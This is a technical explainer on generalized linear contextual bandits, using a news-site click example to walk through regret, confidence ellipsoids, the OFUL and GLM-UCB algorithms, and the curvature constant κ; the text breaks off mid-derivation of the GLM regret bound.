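# Generalized linear contextual bandits: confidence sets, regret bounds, and what changes with neural network rewards

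## What is a generalized linear contextual bandit?

A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem. In each round, a learner sees a description of the situation (the context), picks one of several actions, and receives a reward for that action only. It tries to maximize its total reward, but starts without knowing which actions give high rewards in which contexts. In the generalized linear version, the expected reward of an action is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the weights are unknown. This model is simple enough to allow proofs, and it suits yes-or-no rewards such as clicks, which a linear model fits badly.

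*Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) traces the bandit problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who objected to running a medical trial without regard to early data favouring one drug. The name comes from gambling. In the 1950s, Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two levers and unknown payoffs. It was called a "two-armed bandit" because a slot machine was a "one-armed bandit". Many papers still call an action an "arm".

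### Rounds, rewards and regret

Suppose a news site has room for one featured story. A reader arrives, the site shows an article from its current pool, and the reader clicks or doesn't. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated this problem, for the front page of Yahoo, as a contextual bandit. One round goes like this:

1. A reader arrives. The learner has K actions, the articles in the pool. For each one it sees a feature vector x, a list of d numbers describing this reader together with this article.
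2. The learner shows one article.
3. The reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of an article is therefore the probability that this reader clicks on it.

The number of rounds, T, is the horizon.

The feature vector has to describe the combination of reader and article. If it only listed the reader's features followed by the article's features, the reader's part would add the same amount to every article's weighted sum, and every reader would get the same ranking of articles. Including products of reader features and article features avoids this, because "teenager and gadget story" can then have a different weight from "teenager and pension story". The products make the vector longer, since ten reader features and ten article features give a hundred products.

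The learner sees whether the reader clicked on the article it showed, but never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on the others. This separates a bandit from ordinary prediction, where the data set is complete from the start and the predictor has no influence on what it contains. A bandit learner's choices determine which articles it gets data on, so it has to exploit what it knows, by showing articles that seem good, and also explore, by showing articles it knows little about.

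The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action every time:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds of (expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the chosen action).

If the best article for a reader has a 5% chance of a click and the site shows one with a 3% chance, the regret of that round is 0.02, whether or not the reader clicks. The best article can change with every reader, so regret compares the site with one that already knows everyone's click probabilities. The site cannot compute its own regret because it is still learning those probabilities, so regret is used in proofs and simulations.

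### The reward model and its likelihood equation

With thousands of kinds of reader and a pool that changes by the hour, the site cannot estimate each pairing separately. It needs a model that carries information from one pairing to another. In 2010 Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, in *Parametric Bandits*, proposed the one at issue here:

E[reward] = μ(xᵀθ*).

The vector θ* holds d unknown weights, the same for all readers and articles. The score xᵀθ* is the weighted sum of the features, and the link function μ, which statisticians call the inverse link, turns the score into an expected reward. Filippi and colleagues studied a fixed set of actions with no context. In *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, Li, Lu and Zhou (2017) analysed the version with K new feature vectors in every round.

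Three links cover most uses. The linear link, μ(z) = z, gives the ordinary linear bandit. The logistic link, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, so it suits clicks. For example, a score of −3 means a click probability of 4.7%, and a score of −2 means 11.9%. The Poisson link, μ(z) = eᶻ, suits counts, such as the number of pages a reader opens. All three functions are increasing, so the article with the highest score also has the highest expected reward. A learner that knows θ* can therefore rank articles without the link, but it needs the link to learn θ* from rewards.

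The usual estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ under which the observed rewards were most probable. For a click or non-click r at score z, the logarithm of the logistic probability is rz − log(1 + eᶻ). Its derivative with respect to z is r − μ(z). Since z = xᵀθ, the derivative with respect to θ has an extra factor x. Summing over past rounds and setting the total to zero gives the likelihood equation:

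sum over past rounds of (reward − μ(xᵀθ)) x = 0.

The linear model with Gaussian noise and the Poisson model lead to the same equation, each with its own μ. For example, if one feature is 1 for sports stories and 0 for all others, the line of the equation for that feature sets the sum of the predicted click probabilities of the sports stories shown so far equal to the number of clicks they got.

The equation also works when the rewards don't follow the assumed distribution, as long as the formula for their mean is right. At the true θ*, each term is the noise in one reward times a feature vector, and the noise has mean zero, so the sum does too. Filippi and colleagues use the solution in this more general setting, where it is called the quasi-likelihood estimate. It converges to θ* under general conditions, provided the features of the played actions keep accumulating in every direction.

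The log-likelihood has at most one maximizer once the feature vectors played so far span all d dimensions, because it then curves downward everywhere, in every direction. Its second derivative along a direction v in weight space is minus the sum of μ′(xᵀθ)(xᵀv)² over past rounds. Since the slope μ′ is positive, this is negative unless every played vector is perpendicular to v, which cannot happen when the vectors span the space.

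The log-likelihood may have no maximum, however. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) show in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that, if the features span the space, the logistic estimate fails to exist exactly when some nonzero θ gives every click a score of at least zero and every non-click a score of at most zero. This is not rare on a news site. If the first twenty readers click on nothing and one feature is a positive constant, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on that feature goes to minus infinity. The usual fix, which *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) adopts, is to subtract a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood. The penalty makes the function curve downward in every direction, so it has exactly one maximum from the first round on.

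### Why showing the best-looking article can fail

Given an estimate of θ*, the obvious policy is greed: always take the action with the highest estimated reward. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show how this goes wrong with two actions and no features. Action 1 pays exactly ½ every time. Action 2 pays 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so it is better by ¼ per round. The learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average. With probability ¼ the trial of action 2 pays 0. Its average is then 0 against ½, the learner never returns to it, and so the average never gets a chance to recover. Each further round costs ¼. Averaged over good and bad luck, the regret is at least (T − 2)/16, which grows in proportion to T. (Bad luck later on can trap the learner too. A gambler's-ruin calculation puts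 the total chance of ending up on action 1 at one in three.)

A learner that always shows the article with the highest average can also get stuck on the worse one when click rates are low. Suppose two articles have click probabilities of 10% and 5%, and the learner shows each once and breaks ties at random. In 85.5% of runs neither gets a click, so the learner picks between them at random until a reader clicks. After that it shows only the clicked article, because the other's average is still zero. That first click goes to the worse article one time in three. Including the runs in which only the worse article got a click on its first showing, the learner settles on it permanently in about 33% of runs. Over a million readers, each such run gets about 50,000 fewer clicks than always showing the better article would.

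A shared model sometimes lets a greedy learner succeed, because data on one action are informative about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that success depends on whether the problem has a decoy, which is a wrong model that correctly predicts the reward of the action it ranks best, even though that action is actually suboptimal. For example, suppose two actions have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the link is logistic, and the true weights are (0, 1). The click probabilities are then 50% for the first action and 73% for the second. The weights (0, −1) are a decoy because they correctly predict 50% for the first action but wrongly predict 27% for the second, so they rank the first action best. A greedy learner that adopts these weights plays the first action forever, because the results it sees agree with its predictions.

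For model classes with finitely many candidates, Slivkins and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, whatever data it starts from, if and only if no decoy exists. If a decoy exists, the algorithm gets stuck on it with positive probability after a single trial of each action for each context. That probability can be very small, and the theorem's lower bound on it shrinks exponentially in the number of context-action pairs, so this long-run result may not tell us much about any particular site. In linear bandits without contexts, almost every instance has a decoy. With contexts, the greedy algorithm succeeds if each action's feature vectors vary enough from round to round to span all d dimensions, because then any way of choosing articles produces data in every direction. The two-action example above lacks this variation, but a news site with varied readers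 may have it and so may need little deliberate exploration.

### What regret of order √T means

A learner can avoid this trap by exploring on purpose. The simplest method, ε-greedy, shows a random article in a small fraction ε of the rounds and the one with the highest estimated reward otherwise. Without features, the random rounds add at most εT to the regret. By round t, each of the K actions has had about εt/K random trials, so its estimated reward is off by roughly √(K/(εt)). Over T rounds, these errors add about √(KT/ε). Setting ε near (K/T)^(1/3) balances the two terms, and Foster and Rakhlin prove that the regret is then of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms.

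More careful methods, many of which use a confidence set (a region that contains θ* with high probability), reduce the growth of regret to order √T. The average loss per round is then of order 1/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. If the constant in front is 1, the total loss over a million rounds is 1,000 clicks, or 0.001 per reader, compared with 0.01 per reader for T^(2/3) regret. Halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds with √T regret and eight times as many with T^(2/3) regret. The average loss of a greedy algorithm stuck on the wrong article does not shrink.

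Nobody should hope for much better than √T in the worst case. Telling apart two articles whose click probabilities differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² showings. If Δ happens to be 1/√T, the whole horizon is barely long enough, and a learner that cannot tell which is which loses on the order of T × 1/√T = √T. Foster and Rakhlin give the matching theorem for K actions without features: every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some instance. (On an instance with a fixed gap, good methods do far better, with regret that grows only like log T.)

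The constant in a regret bound deserves as much attention as the exponent. Clicks lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and a bound of C√T is uninformative until T is larger than C². If C = 1,000, T must exceed one million readers.

### The assumptions, and the constant κ

Regret bounds for this model rely on a few conditions, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, state in what is now close to the standard form.

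Every feature vector has length (Euclidean norm) at most 1. This is a choice of units, since one can shrink the features and scale up θ* by the same factor.

The weights are also bounded, with ‖θ*‖ ≤ S, and the learner knows S. Together with the first condition, this keeps every score between −S and S. Knowing S is a strong assumption, because in practice a news site has to choose S without knowing ‖θ*‖. If the site sets S too low, θ* lies outside the region the algorithm considers and the guarantee no longer holds.

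The noise, meaning the reward minus its expectation, has mean zero given everything that happened before. The condition refers to the past because the learner's choices depend on earlier clicks, so the data are not independent samples. Proofs also need a limit on how widely the noise can vary, which clicks satisfy automatically because the reward is 0 or 1.

The last and strongest of the four assumptions is realizability, which requires that some θ* satisfy E[reward] = μ(xᵀθ*) exactly for every reader and article. The features and link must be right, and the weights must stay fixed over time, but real news goes stale within hours. *Single Index Bandits* (2025) relaxes this assumption by treating the link as unknown, which adds a factor to the regret bound equal to the inverse of the link's average slope.

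The slope of the link matters because the learner observes rewards but has to work out scores. Where μ is steep, a small change in score visibly changes the click rate. Where μ is flat, quite different scores produce nearly the same clicks, and telling them apart takes many readers. The curvature constant κ records the worst case:

κ = the largest value of 1/μ′(xᵀθ) over all features with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and all weights with ‖θ‖ ≤ S.

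For the logistic link, 1/μ′(z) = eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ, which is largest at the ends of the interval, z = ±S.

| Link | Typical reward | 1/μ′(z) | κ for S = 3 | κ for S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any real number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | click or no click | eᶻ + 2 + e⁻ᶻ | about 22 | about 150 |
| Poisson | count | e⁻ᶻ | about 20 | about 148 |

So κ grows like eˢ for both nonlinear links, and choosing a large S to be safe weakens the theoretical guarantees. For the logistic link, 1/μ′ equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the click probability, so an article with one click per thousand showings makes κ at least about 1,000, the figure Faury and colleagues give as typical of click prediction. That article's score is −6.9, so S must be at least 6.9.

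Some papers define κ as the smallest slope instead of its reciprocal. Li, Lu and Zhou do this, taking the minimum only over weights within distance 1 of θ*, so 1/κ in their bounds corresponds to κ in the convention above. Filippi and colleagues write the smallest slope as c_μ. Their regret bound is proportional to 1/c_μ, so a site with one click per thousand showings has a factor of a thousand in front of √T.

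## How does a confidence set lead to a regret bound when rewards are linear?

With the linear link, μ(z) = z, the expected reward of an action is its score xᵀθ*. Most proofs for other links start from the linear proof and change the steps that no longer hold, so it is worth giving in full. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gave the proof its usual form. The paper's algorithm, OFUL, keeps a confidence set around an estimate of θ* and in each round plays the action with the highest reward under the most favourable weights in that set. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

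The proof bounds the error of the estimate, uses that bound to limit the regret of each round, and then sums the regret over all rounds.

### The estimate and its error

The learner estimates θ* by ridge regression, which picks the θ that minimizes

sum over past rounds of (reward − xᵀθ)² + λ‖θ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the likelihood equation with a penalty, as for the logistic link, but now the equation is linear in θ and has an explicit solution:

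θ̂ = V⁻¹ × (sum of reward × x), where V = λI + sum of x xᵀ.

V is the d × d design matrix, and the learner adds x xᵀ to it after every round. Updating its inverse takes about d² operations, however long the history is.

Each reward equals xᵀθ* plus noise η. Putting this into the formula for θ̂ gives the error exactly:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹Z − λV⁻¹θ*, where Z = sum of η x.

The term with Z comes from the noise. The other term is a bias, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. For any action x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error in its estimated reward:

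|xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ*| ≤ w(x) × (√(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) + √λ S).

Here S is the known bound on ‖θ*‖, and w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is the width of x. If all actions are coordinate vectors such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is negligible, V is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of times each action has been played. An action played n times then has width 1/√n, the standard error of an average of n rewards when the noise has variance 1. With general feature vectors, the width of x also shrinks when the learner plays other actions that resemble x.

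The bracket is the same for every action, so what remains is to find out how large √(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) can get.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

If the actions were fixed before any reward arrived, a standard confidence interval would work. With noise of variance 1, the estimate xᵀθ̂ would have a standard error of about w(x), and the interval xᵀθ̂ ± 1.96 w(x) would contain the true mean reward 95% of the time. In a bandit, however, the noise in earlier rewards affects which actions the learner chooses next.

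Suppose an article has a true click probability of 50%, and the site shows it a second time only if the first reader clicks. The article's observed click rate is then 0 in half of all cases, ½ in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, which averages 37.5%. This is below 50% because the site collects more data after a click, which can correct a lucky start, but none after a miss.

Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, simulated this with two actions that both had an expected reward of 0.3. They ran an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 for 1,000 rounds and repeated the run 5,000 times. The error of the least-squares estimate, divided by its nominal standard error, was far from normally distributed. The normal approximation requires the share of rounds going to each action to approach a fixed number, but this share never settled down. In some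 runs one action got most of the plays and in others the other did, depending on early luck.

The regret proof also needs intervals that are right in every round, but an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single round chosen in advance. If the learner checks such an interval after each of 100 normally distributed observations, the interval misses the true mean at least once in about 37% of runs. If the learner keeps checking forever, a miss is certain. Optimism makes the problem worse, because an optimistic learner picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end, and that interval is often wrong.

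Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier works that overlooked the dependence, including the 2010 paper on Yahoo's front page. Khamaru and colleagues propose a different remedy, a corrected estimate whose error is asymptotically normal. It needs weaker assumptions about the noise, but its guarantee is for large samples and doesn't cover all rounds at once, so it can't replace the confidence set in this proof.

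### An ellipsoid that holds in every round

The proof assumes that the noise η has light tails, meaning that for every number a, the average of exp(aη) given the past is at most exp(a²R²/2). The constant R acts like a standard deviation. Noise with mean zero that always lies in an interval of length 1, such as the noise in a click, satisfies this with R = ½.

The self-normalized inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in all rounds:

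ZᵀV⁻¹Z ≤ R² × (2 log(1/δ) + log(det V/λᵈ)).

The name refers to V, which comes from the same data as Z and is used to measure Z's size. The inequality holds however the learner chooses its actions, as long as it chooses x before that round's noise arrives.

The proof, for R = 1, fixes any vector u and tracks a product that starts at 1 and is multiplied in every round by exp(uᵀx η − ½(uᵀx)²). Since uᵀx is fixed before η is drawn, the light-tail condition ensures that each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. The expected value of the running product is therefore at most 1, however the actions are chosen and whenever we stop.

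A large Z would make some gamblers rich, namely those whose u happened to point in the right direction. Nobody knows that direction in advance, so the proof averages over all u, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. The average can be computed exactly, and it equals

√(λᵈ/det V) × exp(½ ZᵀV⁻¹Z).

Its expected value is also at most 1. If the gambler quits the first time this fortune reaches 1/δ, the expected fortune is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the inequality, which holds in all rounds simultaneously because the gambler can quit in any round. The term log(det V/λᵈ) appears because u is not known beforehand.

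Together with the bias term, this gives the confidence set. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round, θ* satisfies

√((θ* − θ̂)ᵀV(θ* − θ̂)) ≤ β, where β = R√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det V/λᵈ)) + √λ S.

The set of all θ that satisfy this is an ellipsoid around θ̂ with radius β. It is long in directions where the learner has little data and short in the others. Equivalently, the estimated rewards of all actions x are simultaneously within β w(x) of their true values.

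Each feature vector has length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of V add up to at most λd + T. Their product, det V, is largest when they are all equal, which gives det V ≤ (λ + T/d)ᵈ. So log(det V/λᵈ) is at most d log(1 + T/(λd)), and β grows on the order of √(d log T).

For a click model with d = 10, S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the radius after a million rounds is at most 6.6. An ordinary 95% interval would use 0.98, so the ellipsoid's intervals are nearly seven times as wide. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, used an ellipsoid of the same shape with a radius of order √d log T. That order is larger by only a factor of √(log T), but with the numbers above the older formula gives a radius of about 378. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran both algorithms ten times on an easy two-dimensional problem and found that the smaller set cut regret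 by about a factor of ten. This is only one problem, but a large difference is expected from the radii alone.

A better proof could not, in general, bring 6.6 down to about 1. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, an earlier version of their paper, that the logarithm of the number of rounds has to stay in a bound of this kind. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) show in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that the log-determinant can be unavoidable too. They studied linear models with infinitely many features, where log(det V/λᵈ) has a counterpart called the information gain, which can grow like a power of the number of rounds. For one such model, they built a rule for choosing data under which the error at a single point, fixed before any data arrived, is of the order of √(information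 gain) widths with probability at least 6/11. If the data were fixed in advance, that multiple of the width would typically be only logarithmic. Their construction is a worst case, and the question is still open for some of the most popular kernels.

### Optimism bounds the regret of one round

Over the ellipsoid, the largest possible reward of an action x is

index(x) = xᵀθ̂ + β w(x).

The learner plays the action with the highest index. Suppose there are two actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learner has played the first action 100 times and the second 4 times, the estimated rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the radius is 1. Ignoring λ, the widths are 1/√100 = 0.1 and 1/√4 = 0.5.

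| Action | Plays | Estimate | Width | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A greedy learner would play (1, 0), while the optimistic learner plays (0, 1). If the estimate for (0, 1) stays at 0.5 and the radius at 1, its index falls to 0.7 after 21 more rounds, when it has 25 plays. If the true rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, those rounds add 21 × 0.1 = 2.1 to the regret. If the true reward of (0, 1) is 0.8, the optimistic learner finds the better action, which the greedy learner might never do.

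Now suppose a third action, (0.71, 0.71), becomes available. The learner has never played it, but the model already gives it an estimated reward of 0.78 with a confidence width of 0.36. Its index is 1.14, so the learner plays it next.

The regret bound for one round follows from a chain of inequalities. Write x* for the best action and x for the chosen one. As long as θ* is in the ellipsoid,

x*ᵀθ* ≤ index(x*) ≤ index(x) = xᵀθ̂ + β w(x) ≤ xᵀθ* + 2β w(x).

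The index of the best action is at least its true reward, because θ* is one of the candidates over which the index takes the maximum. The chosen action has the highest index by definition. The last step uses the fact that the estimate for x is off by at most β w(x). Subtracting xᵀθ* from both ends gives

regret of the round ≤ 2β w(x).

In the two-action example, the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.0. The actual regret is at most 0.61, the largest gap between the two rewards anywhere in the ellipsoid, but the simple bound is enough for what follows.

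The only width in the bound is that of the action the learner plays. For a greedy learner, the same kind of calculation gives β w(x) + β w(x*), and w(x*) need not shrink if the learner never plays x*. Under optimism, regret in a round can be large only if the learner plays an action with a large width, and playing that action reduces its width.

### Adding up the widths

The elliptical potential lemma limits how often the learner can play an action with a large width. Playing x changes V to V + x xᵀ, which multiplies the determinant of V by exactly 1 + w(x)². In the example, V has determinant 100 × 4 = 400. Playing (0, 1) raises it to 100 × 5 = 500, a factor of 1.25 = 1 + 0.5², while playing (1, 0) raises it only to 404.

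The determinant starts at λᵈ, so after T rounds

log(det V/λᵈ) = sum of log(1 + w(x)²) over all rounds.

The left side is at most d log(1 + T/(λd)), as shown above, which limits the number of rounds with a large width. With d = 10, λ = 1 and a million rounds, the width of the chosen action can be 0.5 or more in at most 515 rounds, and 0.1 or more in at most about 11,600. These limits hold for any order of contexts and any way of choosing actions.

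If λ is at least 1, no width exceeds 1. As Faury and colleagues write out in a few lines, the inequality log(1 + u) ≥ u/2 for u between 0 and 1 then turns the sum of logarithms into a sum of squares:

sum of w(x)² over all rounds ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(λd)).

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the idea to 1979 work on least squares by Lai, Robbins and Wei. Recent extensions include *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026), which removes the condition that the starting matrix be at least the identity.

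The regret is a sum of widths, though, and the lemma bounds a sum of squared widths. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects them, since the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. With β as the largest radius over the T rounds,

Regret(T) ≤ 2β × sum of w(x) ≤ 2β √(2Td log(1 + T/(λd))).

The radius is of order √(d log T) and the square root is of order √(dT log T), so with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is of order d√T log T. One factor of √d comes from the size of the confidence set and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

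In the click model with ten features, this formula gives a regret bound of about 200,000 clicks for a million readers, or 0.2 clicks per reader. Most news sites would find this bound useless because their click rates will never be that high. The bound falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 19,000 rounds.

The regret bound grows only as (log T)² if, in every round, the best action's expected reward exceeds every other action's by at least Δ. The regret of a round is then either 0 or at least Δ, so it is at most its square divided by Δ. Summing the squares as before, but without the Cauchy–Schwarz step, gives a total regret of at most (8β²/Δ) × d log(1 + T/(λd)), which is of order d² (log T)²/Δ. With the numbers above, this improves on 200,000 only if Δ exceeds about 0.2.

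The determinant also helps reduce computation. With K listed actions, finding the highest index is easy, but with a continuous set of actions it requires maximizing over actions and weights jointly, which is NP-hard in general. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore have the learner recompute its optimistic weights only when det V has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last time. Until then, the old ellipsoid is at most √(1 + C) times too wide in any direction, and the regret bound rises by about that factor. If the learner waits for the determinant to double, it recomputes at most 166 times in a million rounds with ten features. In their two-dimensional experiment, a version of this algorithm had similar regret with about 350 times less computation.

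### No algorithm does much better with many actions

Dani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, showing that for some large action sets, every algorithm has regret of order d√T on some instance. The following simpler construction comes from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook and appears in *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2026).

The actions are all vectors whose d entries lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is normal with variance 1. Each weight in θ* is either +1/√T or −1/√T, and the learner doesn't know which. The best action has entry 1 where the weight is positive and −1 where it is negative. Every entry with the wrong sign adds at least 1/√T to that round's regret.

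Compare two worlds that differ only in the sign of one weight. The expected reward of any action differs between them by at most 2/√T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how well data distinguish two distributions, is half the squared difference in means for normal distributions, so it is at most 2/T per round. Over T rounds it adds up to at most 2, whichever actions the learner picks. Any rule for guessing the sign must therefore fail in one of the worlds with probability at least e⁻²/4, about 3%. Failure means playing the wrong sign in at least half of the rounds, which gives a regret of at least (T/2) × (1/√T) = √T/2.

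The same argument applies to each of the d weights. Averaging over all sign patterns shows that on at least one of them the expected regret is at least

d × (√T/2) × (e⁻²/4) ≈ 0.017 d√T.

The action vectors here have length up to √d, not 1. Dividing them by √d and multiplying the weights by √d leaves every reward unchanged. The weights then have length d/√T, which is at most 1 when T ≥ d².

So the rate d√T is right, but the constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. For ten features, a million rounds and noise of variance 1, the lower bound is about 170 and the upper bound is about 370,000. Neither number is a forecast of a learner's actual regret.

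The logarithmic factors in the regret bound depend on the action set. If the set can change from round to round, as with a news site's articles, a factor of √(log T) is unavoidable. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) proves a lower bound of order d√(T log(T/d)) when the number of actions is exponential in d. If the set is a fixed ellipsoid, no logarithm is needed. *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret matches the paper's lower bound up to a constant.

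How regret grows with d also depends on the set of actions. According to *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (2014), the optimal rate is d√T on the hypercube but √(dT), up to logarithms, on the simplex, the set of vectors with nonnegative entries that add up to 1. On the simplex the best action is always one of the d corners, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit with d actions. More generally, the rate falls to √(dT) when the number of actions is small.

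### What the proof used

The regret bound rests on three properties of the linear model, all of which are in doubt for a neural network.

Ridge regression has a closed-form solution, so the learner can compute exactly the estimate θ̂ that the proof analyzes. The expression for θ̂ − θ* holds only for this solution, so a learner that stopped an optimizer before it converged would have an additional error that the confidence radius doesn't include.

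The learner can compute the radius β, since V comes from the data and R and S are known by assumption, and β grows only like √(d log T). The rest of the argument doesn't depend on how the radius was derived. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) states the regret bound for any sequence of radii, even a random one, provided that θ* stays in the ellipsoid. Proving that a smaller radius is valid therefore gives a smaller regret bound.

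The squared widths have a small sum, at most 2d log(1 + T/(λd)) for every sequence of actions. This bound depends on each action having a fixed feature vector, so that what the learner finds out about a direction stays relevant in all later rounds.

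## What changes when the reward passes through a nonlinear link function?

With a nonlinear link, the likelihood equation has no closed-form solution, so the exact formula for θ̂ − θ* that starts the linear proof is no longer available. The mean value theorem gives a substitute but introduces a factor κ into the regret bound. GLM-UCB, which Filippi and colleagues proposed in 2010, uses this substitute.

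### GLM-UCB line by line

1. In the first d rounds, play d actions whose feature vectors span the space. The design matrix V, here the plain sum of x xᵀ, is then invertible. (Starting V at λI also works.)
2. In every later round, fit θ̂ by solving the likelihood equation numerically, for instance with Newton's method.
3. If ‖θ̂‖ ≤ S, set θ̃ = θ̂. Otherwise let θ̃ be the projection of θ̂ onto the allowed weights, explained below.
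4. Play the action with the highest value of μ(xᵀθ̃) + ρ w(x), which is the predicted reward plus a bonus. Here w(x) is the width of x, and ρ grows slowly with the number of rounds.

With a linear link and no limit on the weights, this algorithm is the optimistic algorithm for linear bandits. The generalized linear version adds the projection and changes the size of ρ.

### When the fit leaves the allowed set

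The constant κ only covers scores between −S and S. If ‖θ̂‖ exceeds S, some predicted scores may fall where the link is flatter than κ allows, and the error bound no longer holds. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) still describes this as the main difficulty of the generalized linear case. Enlarging S until it covers the fit can greatly increase κ. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (Faury, Russac and colleagues, 2021) points out that κ grows exponentially in S, and that known error bounds allow the fit to lie about √(log t) outside the ball of radius S in some directions after t rounds.

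GLM-UCB instead compares two vectors of totals:

Y = sum of reward × x, and g(θ) = sum of μ(xᵀθ) x, both over past rounds.

Y holds the observed totals, and g(θ) holds the totals that the model predicts with weights θ. The fit θ̂ solves g(θ̂) = Y. If θ̂ is not allowed, the algorithm picks the allowed θ whose predicted totals are closest to the observed ones, where the size of a difference u is N(u) = √(uᵀV⁻¹u). This is the same measure used for the noise in the linear proof.

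Suppose the only feature is a constant 1, S is 3, and none of the first ten readers clicks. The likelihood then has no maximum, but the projected estimate is −3, which gives a click probability of 4.7%.

The projection therefore also helps when no maximum-likelihood fit exists, because it needs only the totals Y. With click rewards, there is never a fit right after step 1. At that point there are d linearly independent feature vectors and d rewards, so the likelihood equation requires each predicted probability to equal its reward, 0 or 1, and the logistic function never reaches either value.

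Projecting θ̂ onto the allowed set can be hard to compute. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) notes that it generally means minimizing a non-convex function. Filippi and colleagues first check whether θ̂ is already in the set, and in their experiments it always was. In simulations with weights that drift over time, Faury, Russac and their co-authors found that θ̂ often fell outside it.

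### The mean value argument

The aim is to bound the error in the predicted reward of an action x. Start with the totals. In each past round, the mean value theorem gives

μ(xᵀθ̃) − μ(xᵀθ*) = μ′(z) × xᵀ(θ̃ − θ*)

for some score z between xᵀθ̃ and xᵀθ*. Multiplying by x and summing over past rounds gives

g(θ̃) − g(θ*) = G(θ̃ − θ*), where G = sum of μ′(z) x xᵀ.

G is the design matrix with each round weighted by a slope of the link. Both θ̃ and θ* are allowed parameters, so every z lies between −S and S and every slope is at least 1/κ. Therefore G ⪰ V/κ, and so G⁻¹ ⪯ κV⁻¹.

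Write D for g(θ̃) − g(θ*), so that θ̃ − θ* = G⁻¹D. For any action x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|xᵀ(θ̃ − θ*)| ≤ √(xᵀG⁻¹x) × √(DᵀG⁻¹D) ≤ √κ w(x) × √κ N(D).

Each of the two square roots contributes a factor √κ.

We next bound N(D). The observed totals Y differ from g(θ*) by exactly Z = sum of η x, the noise term of the linear proof. Since θ* is one of the candidates for the projection, g(θ̃) is at least as close to Y as g(θ*) is. By the triangle inequality, N(D) ≤ 2N(Z). Without a projection, g(θ̂) = Y and the factor 2 disappears.

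The link enters once more when the score error becomes a reward error. If L is the largest slope of μ over the allowed scores, then

|μ(xᵀθ̃) − μ(xᵀθ*)| ≤ L |xᵀ(θ̃ − θ*)| ≤ 2Lκ w(x) N(Z).

In the linear case, the bound was w(x) N(Z), apart from the bias due to the penalty. The nonlinear bound is Lκ times as large, and twice that with a projection. The self-normalized inequality doesn't involve the link at all, so N(Z) is still at most a radius β of order √(d log T). For S = 3, Lκ is about 5.5 with the logistic link, whose slope never exceeds ¼. With the Poisson link it is about 400, because both L and κ are about 20. (The theorems of Filippi and colleagues require bounded rewards, so they don't strictly cover Poisson counts.)

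The factor Lκ covers the unlucky case in which all past actions fall on the flattest part of the link, where rewards carry little information about the weights, and the new action falls on the steepest part, where a small error in the score changes the expected reward most.

### The regret bound

Set ρ = 2Lκβ. The index of every action is then at least its true expected reward, and the chain of inequalities from the linear proof applies unchanged, so the regret of a round is at most 2ρ w(x) for the chosen x. By the elliptical potential lemma the widths add up to at most order √(dT log T), so

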